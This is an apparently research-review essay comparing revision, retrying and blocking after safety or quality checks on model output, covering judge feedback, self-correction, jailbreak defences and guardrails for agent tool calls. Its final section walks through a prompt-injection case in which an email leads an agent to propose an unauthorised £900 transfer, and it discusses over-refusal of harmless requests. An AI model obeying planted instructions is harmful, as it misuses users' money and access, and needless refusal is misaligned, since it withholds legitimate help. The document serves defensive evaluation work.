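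Showing the judge some of the requirements worked much better than showing it none. When the judge saw a random selection, 63% on average, its reports raised the pass rate by 4.2 points, compared with 4.8 when it saw them all. When it saw none, its reports lowered the pass rate by 10.1 points. Limiting the model to the judge's most serious complaint reduced that loss to 3.8 points, which was a smaller improvement than showing the judge some of the requirements.

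The same problem could easily arise in safety work. Suppose a developer's policy requires a health assistant to give standard doses of common medicines along with the daily maximum. A judge without access to this policy might flag the paracetamol answer for giving a dose at all. If the model revises accordingly, it could remove the dose and still omit the daily maximum.

The harm probably depends on the type of rule. A judge can recognise instructions for making a bomb without a special policy, but it couldn't infer that an IFEval prompt required a particular keyword. The IFEval result is therefore a better guide to rules specific to one company, such as which medical or financial advice its assistant may give.

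It also matters whether the generator has the policy. The bare instruction to revise worked on IFEval because the models could reread their requirements, and a generator with the safety policy in its prompt could do the same. If only the judge has the policy, the judge's report is the generator's only guide to what to change. The content of the report should then matter much more than it did on IFEval, although none of these experiments tested that case for safety. If only the generator has the policy, a developer would probably do better to withhold the judge's explanation and ask the generator to check its draft against the policy.

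## Can models act on feedback that is correct?

False complaints caused much of the damage in the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, but even with a perfect list of failed requirements, their two small models fixed only about 42% of those failures. Tests on more models show that the success rate depends heavily on which model revises. When feedback from a program identifies the exact problem, the strongest current models nearly always fix it within eight rounds, while many smaller ones repeatedly return the same text.

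### Nineteen models and a perfect report

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang and colleagues ruled out bad feedback as a cause of failure by having the scoring program list every remaining violation in each draft. The model could revise up to eight times, and its earlier drafts and the reports on them stayed in the conversation.

The tasks came in three families. Exact-length tasks required a precise word count, from 10 to 500, and the use of three to five given words or phrases. Lexical tasks required certain words, sometimes in a set position or at the end of a sentence. Compositional tasks set the number of sentences and either banned some words or limited the length of each sentence. With 480 cases in each family and 19 models, the researchers attempted 27,360 runs. The table gives results for eight of the models.

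| Model | First drafts that passed, exact length (%) | Final success, exact length (%) | Final success, lexical (%) | Final success, compositional (%) | Mean final success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 88.1 | 42.9 | 86.7 | 72.6 |
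| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 29.6 | 34.2 | 74.2 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3 | 15.6 | 43.3 | 70.6 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

Model size predicted these results poorly. Llama 3.1 8B, run locally, matched or beat four of the seven models accessed through an API, including Llama 3.1 70B.

The study did not test blind retrying, in which a model starts over without feedback. Every revision started from the previous draft and the full report. The first drafts give a rough ceiling for what blind retrying could have achieved. GPT-5.6 Sol passed the exact-length check on 5.2% of first drafts. If fresh drafts passed at the same rate, at least one of nine (the first draft plus eight retries) would pass at most 38% of the time, and less often if some cases are harder than others. Revision reached 99.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ceiling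 is 27%, compared with 79.4% for revision. For Qwen3 14B, it is 19%, slightly above the 15.6% for revision, so this model might have done as well by starting over.

Feedback that gives an exact word count is close to a best case, because models are bad at counting words themselves. Safety feedback is rarely so precise. The word-count check also doesn't measure quality, so a text could have the right number of words and still read badly.

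### Different revisers, same draft

A model that writes better first drafts has less to fix, which could explain some of these gaps. To test this, Jiang and colleagues took 240 exact-length cases and had pairs of models, each including Llama 3.1 8B, revise identical drafts.

| Other model | Llama's drafts, revised by Llama (%) | Llama's drafts, revised by the other model (%) | Other model's drafts, revised by Llama (%) | Other model's drafts, revised by the other model (%) |
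|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 76.2 | 17.1 | 84.6 | 15.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.2 | 33.8 | 81.2 | 25.4 |
| GLM-4 9B | 76.2 | 12.9 | 85.4 | 8.3 |

On the same drafts, Llama's success rate was 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points higher than the other models', so its advantage comes from revising. It succeeded slightly more often with the other models' drafts than with its own, though the differences could be due to chance.

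### Under-correction, over-correction and no change

The researchers then tested single edits by holding each text fixed and telling the model to add or remove between 1 and 50 words. They plotted the median change in length against the requested change to get a *response curve*, which would be a straight line if the model followed every request exactly. They drew curves for ten models using 24 texts and found similar curves on 48 new texts.

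If a draft is ten words too long, a model can leave the length unchanged, under-correct by removing four words, or over-correct by removing 15. If it removes 25, the draft ends up further from the target than before. Qwen3 32B tended to remove too many words and add too few. The median change for Qwen3 30B-A3B was zero for every request from removing ten words to adding 20.

On the 48 new texts, Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90% of the time, compared with 47% for Qwen3 8B. Qwen3 8B left the length unchanged half the time, and Llama 6% of the time. But Llama increased the error more often (21% against 14%). This probably does little harm in a loop, because a bad edit produces a new report to act on, whereas an unchanged draft produces the same report again.

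Good single edits aren't enough either. Gemma 2 9B's curve was fairly close to the ideal line in both directions, but its final success on exact length was only 29.6%. The curves were also of limited use for predicting edits in the full loop. Using each model's own curve instead of a shared one reduced the average prediction error by 11%, but for six of the nine models tested, predicting no change was even more accurate.

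### Repeated drafts

Most of the runs that failed contained at least one exact repeat of an earlier draft.

| Task family | Failed runs | Repeated an earlier draft | Ended with three identical drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact length | 5,272 | 84.8% | 55.4% |
| Lexical | 4,805 | 78.7% | 48.9% |
| Compositional | 2,093 | 90.2% | 71.2% |

Repetition also predicts later failure. Among exact-length runs that were still failing after four revisions, Jiang and colleagues estimated that the odds of later success were about 95% lower for a run made up entirely of repeats than for one with none. The estimate adjusts for the model, the size of the remaining error and other factors. It doesn't show that repetition causes failure, since a model may repeat an answer because it can't produce a better one.

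One possible remedy is to delete the earlier dialogue, in case the model is copying from it. The researchers took 83 Llama runs and 120 GLM-4 9B runs that had begun to repeat on exact-length tasks. They continued each run twice from the same draft and report, once with the earlier dialogue and once without it. Deleting the dialogue increased the share of runs whose next draft was new by 42 percentage points for Llama and 49 for GLM. Final success rose much less, from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM. Llama's gain was nine more successes, and the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance is about 6% under an exact test.

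On the other two task families, deleting the dialogue changed how often the next draft was new by between −61 and +36 points across nine combinations of model and task. In eight of the nine, final success changed by between −1.4 and +6.2 points, and the ninth had only 11 runs. The effect on repetition was mixed partly because, when a model repeats its draft at the first revision, deleting the dialogue recreates the prompt that led to the repeat. These models always chose the most likely next word, and in 199 of 209 such cases they wrote the same text again.

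### Critiques written with the right answer in view

Reasoning problems allow richer feedback than a list of violations. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the one that tested exact feedback, used GPT-4.1 mini to criticise wrong answers. GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer, along with a worked solution where one existed. Its critique could explain the mistake but couldn't state the final answer. Five models from Meta and Anthropic, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tried again up to ten times on nine tasks.

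Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds, then more slowly. Every model finished below its target, the accuracy it would have reached by acting on all the good feedback it received. On AIME, a school maths competition, even the best models finished 15% to 25% below their targets.

Detailed critiques still helped much more than a bare verdict. Llama 4 Maverick reached about 47% on AIME and 86% on GPQA when told only that its answer was wrong, compared with 73% and 96.5% when given critiques. The 86% is surprisingly low because GPQA questions have four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected answer would be right by its fourth attempt. Instead, models on multiple-choice tasks often went back to the same one or two options.

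The model o4-mini classified the problems that the two versions of Claude 3.7 still got wrong. Depending on the task and version, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the labels they checked. But the category also seems to include cases where the model lacked the necessary knowledge. In one published example, the question is which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution. The model is told to check which crop improved first, and it answers "wheat" again. That advice is little help to a model that doesn't know the expected answer, and wheat is at least a defensible choice.

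A safety evaluator's report can include both the problem ("the maximum is missing") and the correction ("the adult maximum is eight tablets"). The feedback in *Feedback Friction* withheld the solution, so its results probably understate how well models can use a complete safety report.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

In *intrinsic self-correction*, a model reviews and revises its own answer without outside information. This takes fewer resources than any other form of revision, but it relies on the model to detect its own mistakes.

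Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *MatSciBench*, tested self-correction on 1,025 university-level questions in materials science. Five models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, answered each question, looked for problems in the answer and then revised it. The process made 342 answers worse and improved 233, and accuracy fell for four of the five models. In 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had identified a nonexistent fault. In 56% of the cases where a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had repeated it.

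These totals imply that self-correction made about 10% of the right answers wrong and fixed about 14% of the wrong ones. A remediation loop that revised only failing answers would avoid most of these new errors, but a 14% repair rate is low, and generating a new answer from scratch might fix as many.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found much better results on tasks where answers are easy to check. One was SAT, in which the model must set variables to true or false so that a logical formula holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. Self-correction raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 35% to 65% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 76% to 94%. The five models fixed between half and all of their wrong answers and changed very few right ones to wrong.

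On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the same models corrected only 10% to 19% of their wrong answers and changed 27% to 77% of their right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy still rose slightly because the models started with many more wrong answers than right ones. Four of the five initially scored below 17% on these multiple-choice questions, so many of the changes may have been one guess replacing another.

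Stav and colleagues also scored the sub-tasks of a reasoning benchmark for how easily a model could check its answers. Self-correction tended to help more on sub-tasks where checking was easier (a rank correlation of 0.65). They didn't compare self-correction with generating a second independent answer, so their results don't show that it beats blind retrying.

This suggests writing safety policies as requirements that the model can check. For example, a model can easily reread a draft to check whether it follows "State the daily maximum", but not whether it follows "be responsible about medicines". Neither study tested safety policies, so this is an inference.

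### When to stop

None of these studies tested a full remediation loop on unsafe text, so the advice below on stopping, restarting and changing models is also an inference.

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, treat stopping as a trade-off between quality and cost. Let *g*(*x*) be the value of delivering a draft with score *x*, and *c* the cost of one more revision. The value of being in round *k* with that draft is

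*V*ₖ(*x*) = max{ *g*(*x*), −*c* + E[*V*ₖ₊₁(*x*′)] },

where *x*′ is the best score after the next revision. The system should stop when the first term is at least as large as the second, meaning that revising again isn't expected to repay its cost. On a programming benchmark with three models, most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost kept growing at a steady rate.

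When drafts simply pass or fail, the rule simplifies to making the next revision only if *s* × *v* is greater than *c*, where *s* is the revision's chance of passing, *v* is the value of a pass, and *c* is the cost of the revision. If a pass is worth 20 times the cost of a revision, *s* must exceed 5%. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, GLM-5.2's fifth revision fixed about 16% of the exact-length cases still failing, but only 2% of the lexical ones. At that threshold, the model should make the fifth revision on the exact-length task but not on the lexical one.

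This version looks only one step ahead, so it can stop too early. GLM-5.2's first revision fixed only about 5% of drafts that had failed an exact-length requirement, but later revisions were more likely to succeed. A developer should measure the success rate in each round for each type of failure before setting a limit.

Raising the revision limit much further probably won't help many runs pass. Jiang and colleagues extended 144 runs that had failed after eight revisions to as many as 32. Only 12 eventually passed, ten of them by Llama 3.1 8B, and 19 ran out of space in the model's context window.

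Other stopping rules compare drafts with each other. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) reports that changes shrink rapidly when a model keeps refining a text, and proposes stopping once they stay below a threshold. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) proposes stopping when successive drafts mean nearly the same thing. Both rules treat a stable draft as finished. In remediation, a stable draft that still fails the check is stuck, and the system should try something else rather than deliver it.

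### When to start again or change models

An exact repeat is an easily detected and reliable sign that a run is stuck. The system could then discard both the conversation and the draft, and sample again from the original prompt. As with any blind retry, the temperature should be above zero. The experiments on deleting dialogue don't test this approach, because the model still had the failing draft in its context. Adding the failed requirement to the prompt would keep the useful part of the feedback.

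In the nearest evidence, from *Feedback Friction*, raising the temperature a little each round barely helped. Sampling 25 answers at a time and discarding any that had already failed improved accuracy more, but it still fell short of the target. Variety seems to help most when the model can't return to its old answer.

If fresh drafts fail in the same way, a different model may be a better choice. On GLM-4 9B's drafts, Llama succeeded ten times as often as GLM did. *Feedback Friction* also found little overlap between the questions that different models kept getting wrong, so a second model may correct an answer that the first could not. However, the draft-swapping experiment used first drafts, and drafts that are still wrong after several revisions could be harder to fix.

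The replacement model also has to suit the type of failure. Llama 3.1 70B beat Qwen3.7 Plus by 45 points on exact length but lost to it by 22 on lexical tasks. A developer should test candidate replacement models on the kind of draft they will receive, and should also measure utility, given how much of it RAIL Guard's rewriter lost.

### From weak models to strong ones

Much of the evidence on feedback comes from small or old models and may not hold for the strongest current ones. Kumar and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. On exact-length revision, Llama scores 64 points above Qwen, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 20 points above Llama. Given a perfect list of failures, a leading model would probably repair more of them than the models in their experiment did.

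Stronger models also need less help. In the planted-error experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a large model fixed 86% of the errors without feedback and 96% with it, while a small one went from 43% to 78%. The small model's gain in percentage points was nearly four times as large, but feedback removed a larger share of the errors that the large model would otherwise have left (68%, compared with 61% for the small one). With feedback from real conversations, the gap was wider, at 63% for the large model and 36% for the small one.

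If a leading model can fix most of its failures when told only to revise, a detailed report adds little for the average draft. But a remediation system has to deal with the drafts that still fail, and on those a correct report may help a strong model more than a weak one. The 169 drafts that RAIL Guard's self-repair failed to fix came from fairly recent commercial models, so vague reports or an unsuitable pass mark may explain more of those failures than an inability to edit. The study lacks the evidence to separate these causes.

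## Does revision help with harmful requests and toxic text?

Revision makes models' answers less harmful, often by a wide margin. But many of the experiments that show this used harmful requests, for which a filter could have returned an acceptable refusal instead. Revision is more useful when the request is legitimate and only part of the answer is unsafe. The evidence for that case is weaker because few researchers measured how much of the useful part revision kept.

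### When a refusal is enough

If someone asks how to hide a harmful dose of paracetamol in a housemate's food, a good revision has to remove everything they asked for. The result is a refusal, which a filter can supply without another model call. A tailored refusal can still be better than a stock one. If someone asks about a fatal dose because they are thinking of suicide, the answer should leave out the dose and include a crisis line.

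With the headache question, blocking the draft because the daily maximum is missing also throws away the dose, which the person needs.

Many safety benchmarks can't distinguish these cases because they check only whether a response contains harmful content. The table shows the results of applying such a benchmark to both requests.

| Request | Response | Harmlessness score | Good result? |
|---|---|---|---|
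| Hide a dose in food | Instructions | 0 | No |
| Hide a dose in food | Refusal | 1 | Yes |
| Dose for a headache | Dose without the maximum | 0 | Partly |
| Dose for a headache | Refusal | 1 | No |
| Dose for a headache | Dose with the maximum | 1 | Yes |

Refusing the headache question scores as well as answering it properly. If a benchmark contains only harmful requests, a filter's false alarms also cost nothing. Let *p* again be the share of drafts that are safe and *b* the share of unsafe drafts that the evaluator accepts. A system that replaces every rejected draft with a refusal gets a harmlessness score of

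1 − (1 − *p*)*b*.

With *p* = 0.04 and *b* = 0.1, the score is 0.90, even though the model itself complies with nearly every harmful request. Any revision method tested on such a benchmark has to be compared with that baseline.

### Rewriting the safety criterion

*MetaSC* (Gallego, 2025) tested revision on harmful requests. The model answers, criticises its answer against a one-line safety criterion and rewrites the answer. A second model, GPT-4o mini, then reads the whole exchange and rewrites the criterion for the next prompt. The criterion started as "safety and harmless". In one run, it became a sentence about promoting positive dialogue, protecting people from harm and discouraging illegal or unethical activities after a single prompt. Later versions mostly reworded that sentence.

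The test used 52 harmful requests inside role-play *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. Llama Guard 3 marked each final response as safe or unsafe. One comparison used only a system prompt telling the model to avoid illegal or harmful content, and another used self-critique with fixed instructions. The table gives the share of responses marked safe.

| Model | System prompt | Fixed self-critique | MetaSC, criterion frozen after 10 prompts | MetaSC |
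|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Hermes 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hermes 3 405B | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both kinds of revision helped every model. MetaSC's advantage over fixed self-critique was large on Mistral-7B but only one or two prompts on Hermes 405B.

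The study did not test blind retrying, but the system-prompt results suggest how well it would have worked. If 4% of Mistral-7B's drafts are safe, three independent drafts would include a safe one at most 12% of the time. Fixed self-critique, which also takes three model calls, reached 35%, so revision would probably have beaten retrying on this model. The hypothetical filter above would have beaten both with a score of 0.90, slightly higher than MetaSC's 0.88. A filter that used Llama Guard 3 itself would have scored 1.00 if Llama Guard accepts refusals.

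It is also unclear how much continually rewriting the criterion adds. Nothing in the loop checks whether the last revision was safe, and Gallego always tells the second model that the critique and revision were insufficient, even when they weren't. The gain over fixed self-critique may therefore come from having a longer, stricter criterion, which a developer could write once. Consistent with this explanation, results were little worse when the criterion was frozen after ten prompts, except on Hermes 8B. An experimental arm that used the final criterion from the start would have tested this explanation.

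The models are old, and most of these attacks succeeded against most of them when they had only the system prompt. Revision would have less to fix with a current model that refuses more attacks in its first draft.

Gallego also ran 80 prompts from BiGGen, a benchmark in which a judge model scores each answer from 1 to 5 against a prompt-specific rubric. A refusal isn't always a good answer, since the tasks include explaining why a text is controversial and responding to moral dilemmas. The gains were much smaller, with averages of 4.17 for the system prompt, 4.26 for fixed self-critique and 4.46 for MetaSC. MetaSC's largest leads over fixed self-critique were on moral dilemmas (4.48 against 4.00) and on refusing to write code for unethical purposes (4.41 against 3.97). The system prompt alone did best on explaining controversies. Each task had only ten prompts, so the overall average is more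 informative than the score on any single task.

### Revising only the doubtful answers

*SafeBehavior*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), describes a system that refuses clearly harmful cases and revises only the doubtful ones. The model first refuses any request that it classifies as plainly harmful. Otherwise it writes an answer and rates it from 0 (fully compliant with policy) to 1 (severe violation). The system delivers answers that score below 0.3, refuses those above 0.7 and revises the rest. The reviser receives the request, the answer, the policy and a list of the risks found, so this is closed-loop remediation with fairly detailed feedback.

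The rating prompt allows only five scores (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), and only 0.5 falls in the middle band, so the system revises an answer only if it scores exactly 0.5. Zhao and colleagues found that the choice of threshold made little difference. This may be because every lower threshold above 0.25 and up to 0.5, with the upper one set to match, sorts the five scores into the same groups.

SafeBehavior was tested on two 7-billion-parameter models against five kinds of jailbreak. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 16% and 84% of the time. With SafeBehavior, four of the five never succeeded, and the fifth succeeded 5% of the time on one model and 8% on the other.

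Revision contributed little to this result. Zhao and colleagues also ran the stages separately and in pairs, and averaged attack success over the five attacks.

| Stages in use | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| Revision only | 10% |
| Checking the request only | 6% |
| Scoring the answer only | 3% |
| Checking the request and revision | 3% |
| Scoring the answer and revision | 2% |
| Checking the request and scoring the answer | 0% |

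The two stages that can refuse stopped nearly every attack without revision. This is unsurprising because refusal is the best response to most of these requests. Revision is meant to let the system give acceptable answers where it would otherwise refuse, and attack success doesn't measure that.

The researchers generated 150 borderline requests that comply with OpenAI's policy but that a model might refuse. They report that SafeBehavior never mistook a benign request for an attack. But the undefended models made no such mistakes either, and none of the seven rival defences had an error rate above 8%, so the test had little room to show a benefit. The test also counts only requests wrongly treated as attacks, so an answer that lost most of its content in revision would still count as a success. Such losses are likely because the revision prompt puts safety ahead of both the original answer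 and the user's intent, and allows the model to skip anything it is unsure about.

A better test would send borderline requests to three versions of the system, one that blocks doubtful answers, one that retries them and one that revises them, and then rate both the harm and the usefulness of what the user receives. Zhao and colleagues didn't run this test. Verma and colleagues measured usefulness in their comparison, but very few of the drafts were dangerous.

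### Repairing one part of an answer

Han and colleagues' hallucination repairer, part of a system called Wildflare GuardRail, also works only on legitimate requests. In a test on 100 records, it fixed 80.7% of the hallucinated answers.

In their example, the question is when the group behind a live album formed, and the original answer is 1988. According to the report, the group is the Rolling Stones, who formed in 1962, and the repaired answer is "1962". The reviser only had to copy the date from the report, which is useful in practice but easier than removing a dangerous passage and keeping the rest coherent. The reviser also received the source text, which contained the same date, and no arm of the experiment left out the explanation, so the 80.7% can't show how much the explanation helped.

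Partial repair doesn't always need a model. Wildflare GuardRail also uses a short program that finds links in an answer, checks them against a list of malicious sites and adds a warning at the top. In a small test, the program judged 83% of links correctly in about one second, while the best of five language models judged 54% correctly and the models took nine seconds or more. When an unsafe element is this easy to locate, an open-loop edit can protect the user and keep the answer useful.

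### Removing toxic language

Much early work on revising unsafe text concerned *detoxification*, in which a model has to continue a text without insults, profanity or threats. A refusal would be a poor result, because the opening text is often harmless. *N-Critics* (2023) gives an example in which the model continues a complaint about automated phone lines and uses the word "damn". The continuation received three toxicity scores, 57%, 45% and 25%. The model was given these scores and told to write something healthier, and its new version scored 3.5%. The complaint was legitimate, and replacing "damn" would have been enough.

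*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of feedback on 1,000 harmless openings from a set designed to draw out toxic text. Perspective API, a free Google service, scored each draft, and the model received a one-line report such as "The text has 39% toxicity of insult". The model could revise up to four times. In another version of the test, the model produced the toxicity scores itself. The table gives the share of openings for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 50% for toxicity.

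| Model | No revision | Revision from the model's own scores | Revision from Perspective's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 21.0% | 22.7% | 4.5% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 19.2% | 22.3% | 4.0% |

Revising from Perspective's scores removed about four-fifths of the toxicity on this measure, while revising from the model's own scores removed none. The text stayed about as fluent and varied as before, so the models weren't just repeating the same harmless sentence.

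However, Perspective also scored the final results, which favours the arm that used its feedback. The loop stopped when Perspective's score fell below 10%, well under the 50% toxicity threshold. Given enough attempts, a system that discarded drafts until one scored below 10% would also have done perfectly on this test. Revision might need fewer attempts, but Gou and colleagues included no retry arm for toxicity.

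The researchers compared revision with fresh sampling on question answering. The model either revised its wrong answers using critiques based on web searches, or wrote several new answers, from which the researchers kept the one closest to the answer key. Revision did better by an average of 4.5 percentage points with text-davinci-003 and 3.3 with ChatGPT, but fresh sampling did better in five of nine comparisons across three sizes of LLaMA 2. The searches also supplied facts that the fresh answers lacked, so this comparison is weak evidence about toxicity, where the feedback contains only a score and a category.

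A separate rewriter can also learn to detoxify text. Welleck and colleagues' Self-Correct (2023) used Perspective to build pairs of more and less toxic texts, then trained a corrector on them. In results listed by Gou and colleagues, it cut the share of openings with a toxic continuation from 52% to 2.6% for GPT-2, a much older model. The two reinforcement learning methods in the same table, which changed the generator's own weights, did slightly worse, at 3.5% and 4.4%.

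### Telling a model to be moral

*Moral self-correction* is a revise-only method that gives the model a general instruction, such as a request to avoid stereotypes, without identifying any fault in its answer. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, repeated instructions like this for up to ten rounds with Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Toxicity fell at first and then levelled off, and across their experiments performance settled within six rounds on average. They call this convergence, meaning that further rounds stop changing the score, but the text can still be toxic at that point.

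They propose that the instruction activates a moral concept inside the model, which makes its output less variable. To test this, they trained a simple classifier on separate data to recognise toxicity and compared its weights with the model's internal state in each round. When they then inserted immoral instructions in rounds 2, 5 and 8, the internal state immediately became more toxic, despite the earlier rounds of good instructions. Several successful revisions evidently don't protect the next one, which is a reason to check every draft.

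On jailbreaks, Liu and colleagues found that performance improved in the first round and didn't change afterwards. In that round the instruction accompanied the original question, so the gain came from a better prompt, before the model had revised anything. The researchers also class this task as multiple choice, which makes it weak evidence about rewriting harmful text.

General instructions may also produce the wrong kind of edit. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) reports that moral self-correction tends to append text to the previous answer and fails to remove toxic phrases. Appending text is the right fix for an answer that omits the maximum daily dose, but a bad one for an answer that recommends a dangerous dose, because the user may read the dose and ignore the caveat. Outside feedback that identifies the dangerous sentence might lead the model to delete it, but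 the paper leaves the effect of outside feedback as an open question.

### Turning scores into advice

More recent work compares revision with best-of-N selection and checks for over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests. *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with five answers scored by a reward model. The generator writes an explanation of why the best answer is better than the worst, turns it into advice and writes five new answers. After two rounds of revision, the system returns the highest-scoring of all 15 answers.

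Li and colleagues compared this method with best-of-30 and best-of-60. A GPT-4-based judge preferred the revised answers 65.2% of the time against best-of-30 and 57.5% against best-of-60. The generator wrote 19 texts instead of 30 or 60, including two critiques and two sets of advice, though it also needed extra computation to read the critiques and advice. Few comparisons allow the open-loop method so many drafts, so this is good evidence that written advice can improve answers more than extra drafts do. But the prompts came from general tests of helpfulness and human preference, not from the study's two safety tests.

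The advice seems to matter too. In a simpler version of the method, the generator revised the best answer so far without comparing it with a bad one. For models that already had preference training, this barely raised the reward score, while the full method kept raising it. The generator also has to be capable enough to use the advice, since Llama 3.1 8B's scores fell over the rounds.

Li and colleagues measured safety with two benchmarks. On BeaverTails, a set of prompts, they report the average score from a reward model, where a less negative number is better. XSTest mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, and a model gets credit for refusing the dangerous requests and answering the harmless ones.

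| Model | BeaverTails, before | BeaverTails, after | XSTest, before (%) | XSTest, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | −6.4 | −3.6 | 88.7 | 89.6 |
| Mistral Small | −5.2 | −3.4 | 87.1 | 90.7 |

The BeaverTails gains are hard to interpret because the reward model that guided the revisions also scored the results. Another result suggests that the gains don't come only from fitting the scorer. When the researchers used a different reward model to guide revisions by a version of Llama 3.1 70B that had no preference training, the final answers scored −4.1, better than the −4.8 they got when the scoring model was the guide.

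XSTest provides a more independent check, because a separate model, WildGuard, classified each response as a refusal or not. Accuracy rose by 0.9 and 3.6 points, whereas it should have fallen if the revisions had made the models refuse everything that sounded risky. Because accuracy counts both kinds of error together, it could still have risen if the models refused more harmless requests but gave fewer dangerous answers.

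More revision improved one measure but not the other. When Li and colleagues increased the budget for the Llama version without preference training from two rounds of five answers to five rounds of 20, its BeaverTails reward score improved from −4.8 to −4.1, but its XSTest accuracy fell from 90.4% to 89.6%. The drop in accuracy is small and may be noise, but a developer who tracked only the reward score would have missed it.

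## Does returning a blocked tool call to the agent work better than stopping it?

When an attacker tries to hijack an agent that has a legitimate task, returning the blocked call to the agent usually works better than ending the run. In the closest comparison, agents that received feedback completed more of their tasks, and only slightly more attacks succeeded. When the user's request is itself harmful, there is no legitimate task to complete, and stopping works at least as well.

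An agent's tool call is only a written request until the surrounding software executes it, so the software can check the call before it has any effect. Checking afterwards may be too late, since a bank transfer or a deleted file can be hard to recover.

Stopping an agent is also more disruptive than blocking a chatbot's answer, because it abandons all the remaining steps of the run. It can leave the work half done, for example with a flight booked but no hotel.

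### From a blocked call to a second check

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an £84 gas bill that arrived by email. An attacker has added an instruction to the email: send £900 to another account first, to "verify" the payer. Planting instructions in material that an agent will read is called *prompt injection*. The agent follows the planted instruction and proposes a £900 transfer.

Before the software executes the transfer, a guardrail model compares it with the user's request and with what the agent has read. It blocks the call and returns a report stating that the user asked only to pay the gas bill and that the instruction to send £900 came from the email. The agent then proposes paying £84 to the gas company. The guardrail checks this call too and allows it because it matches the request. Without the second check, the agent could send the £900 in two instalments.

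Ending the run at the first alarm would have kept the £900 safe but left the bill unpaid. Retrying without feedback is also less likely to work here than for most text, because the email is still in the agent's context and may mislead it again.

If a guard ends a run at the first alarm, the run is the same as an unguarded one up to that point. Apart from chance variation, stopping therefore can't complete any task that the unguarded agent would have failed, however good the detector is. If agents that receive feedback complete more tasks than the unguarded agent, a better detector can't be the whole explanation. Comparing against the unguarded completion rate helps in judging studies that don't test stopping and revising with the same detector.

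### Stopping and feedback with nearly the same detector

In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail model called TS-Guard to check each tool call before execution. TS-Guard writes a short analysis, judges whether the user's request is malicious and whether the agent is under attack, and rates the call as safe, doubtful or harmful. In the feedback arm, the agent received this report and could revise its plan. In the stopping arm, TS-Guard worked inside LlamaFirewall, an existing guardrail system that ends the run when it detects a threat.

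The table shows results for agents built on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B. AgentDojo is a set of tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack, with injections hidden in tool results. ASB (Agent Security Bench) covers ten fields, such as finance and medicine. It puts direct attacks in the user's message and indirect attacks in tool results. All figures are percentages.

| Agent and test | Attacks that succeed: no guardrail | Stopping | Feedback | Legitimate tasks completed: no guardrail | Stopping | Feedback |
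|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 56.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 26.9 | 20.8 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4o, ASB direct | 82.3 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 12.5 | 2.8 | 18.9 |
| GPT-4o, ASB indirect | 80.0 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 48.0 | 46.6 | 49.0 |
| Qwen, AgentDojo | 17.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 42.6 | 36.5 | 42.7 |
| Qwen, ASB direct | 95.3 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 18.8 | 4.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen, ASB indirect | 86.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 58.1 |

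Stopping was slightly safer in every row, by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points, but feedback completed 2 to 26 points more of the legitimate tasks. Per 1,000 attacked tasks on AgentDojo, GPT-4o with feedback completed about 220 more tasks and let through two more attacks. On ASB's indirect attacks, it completed only 24 more tasks and let through seven more attacks, so stopping is better there if a successful attack does more than about three times as much harm as a completed task does good. Both comparisons are rough, because such small differences in attack success could be due to chance.

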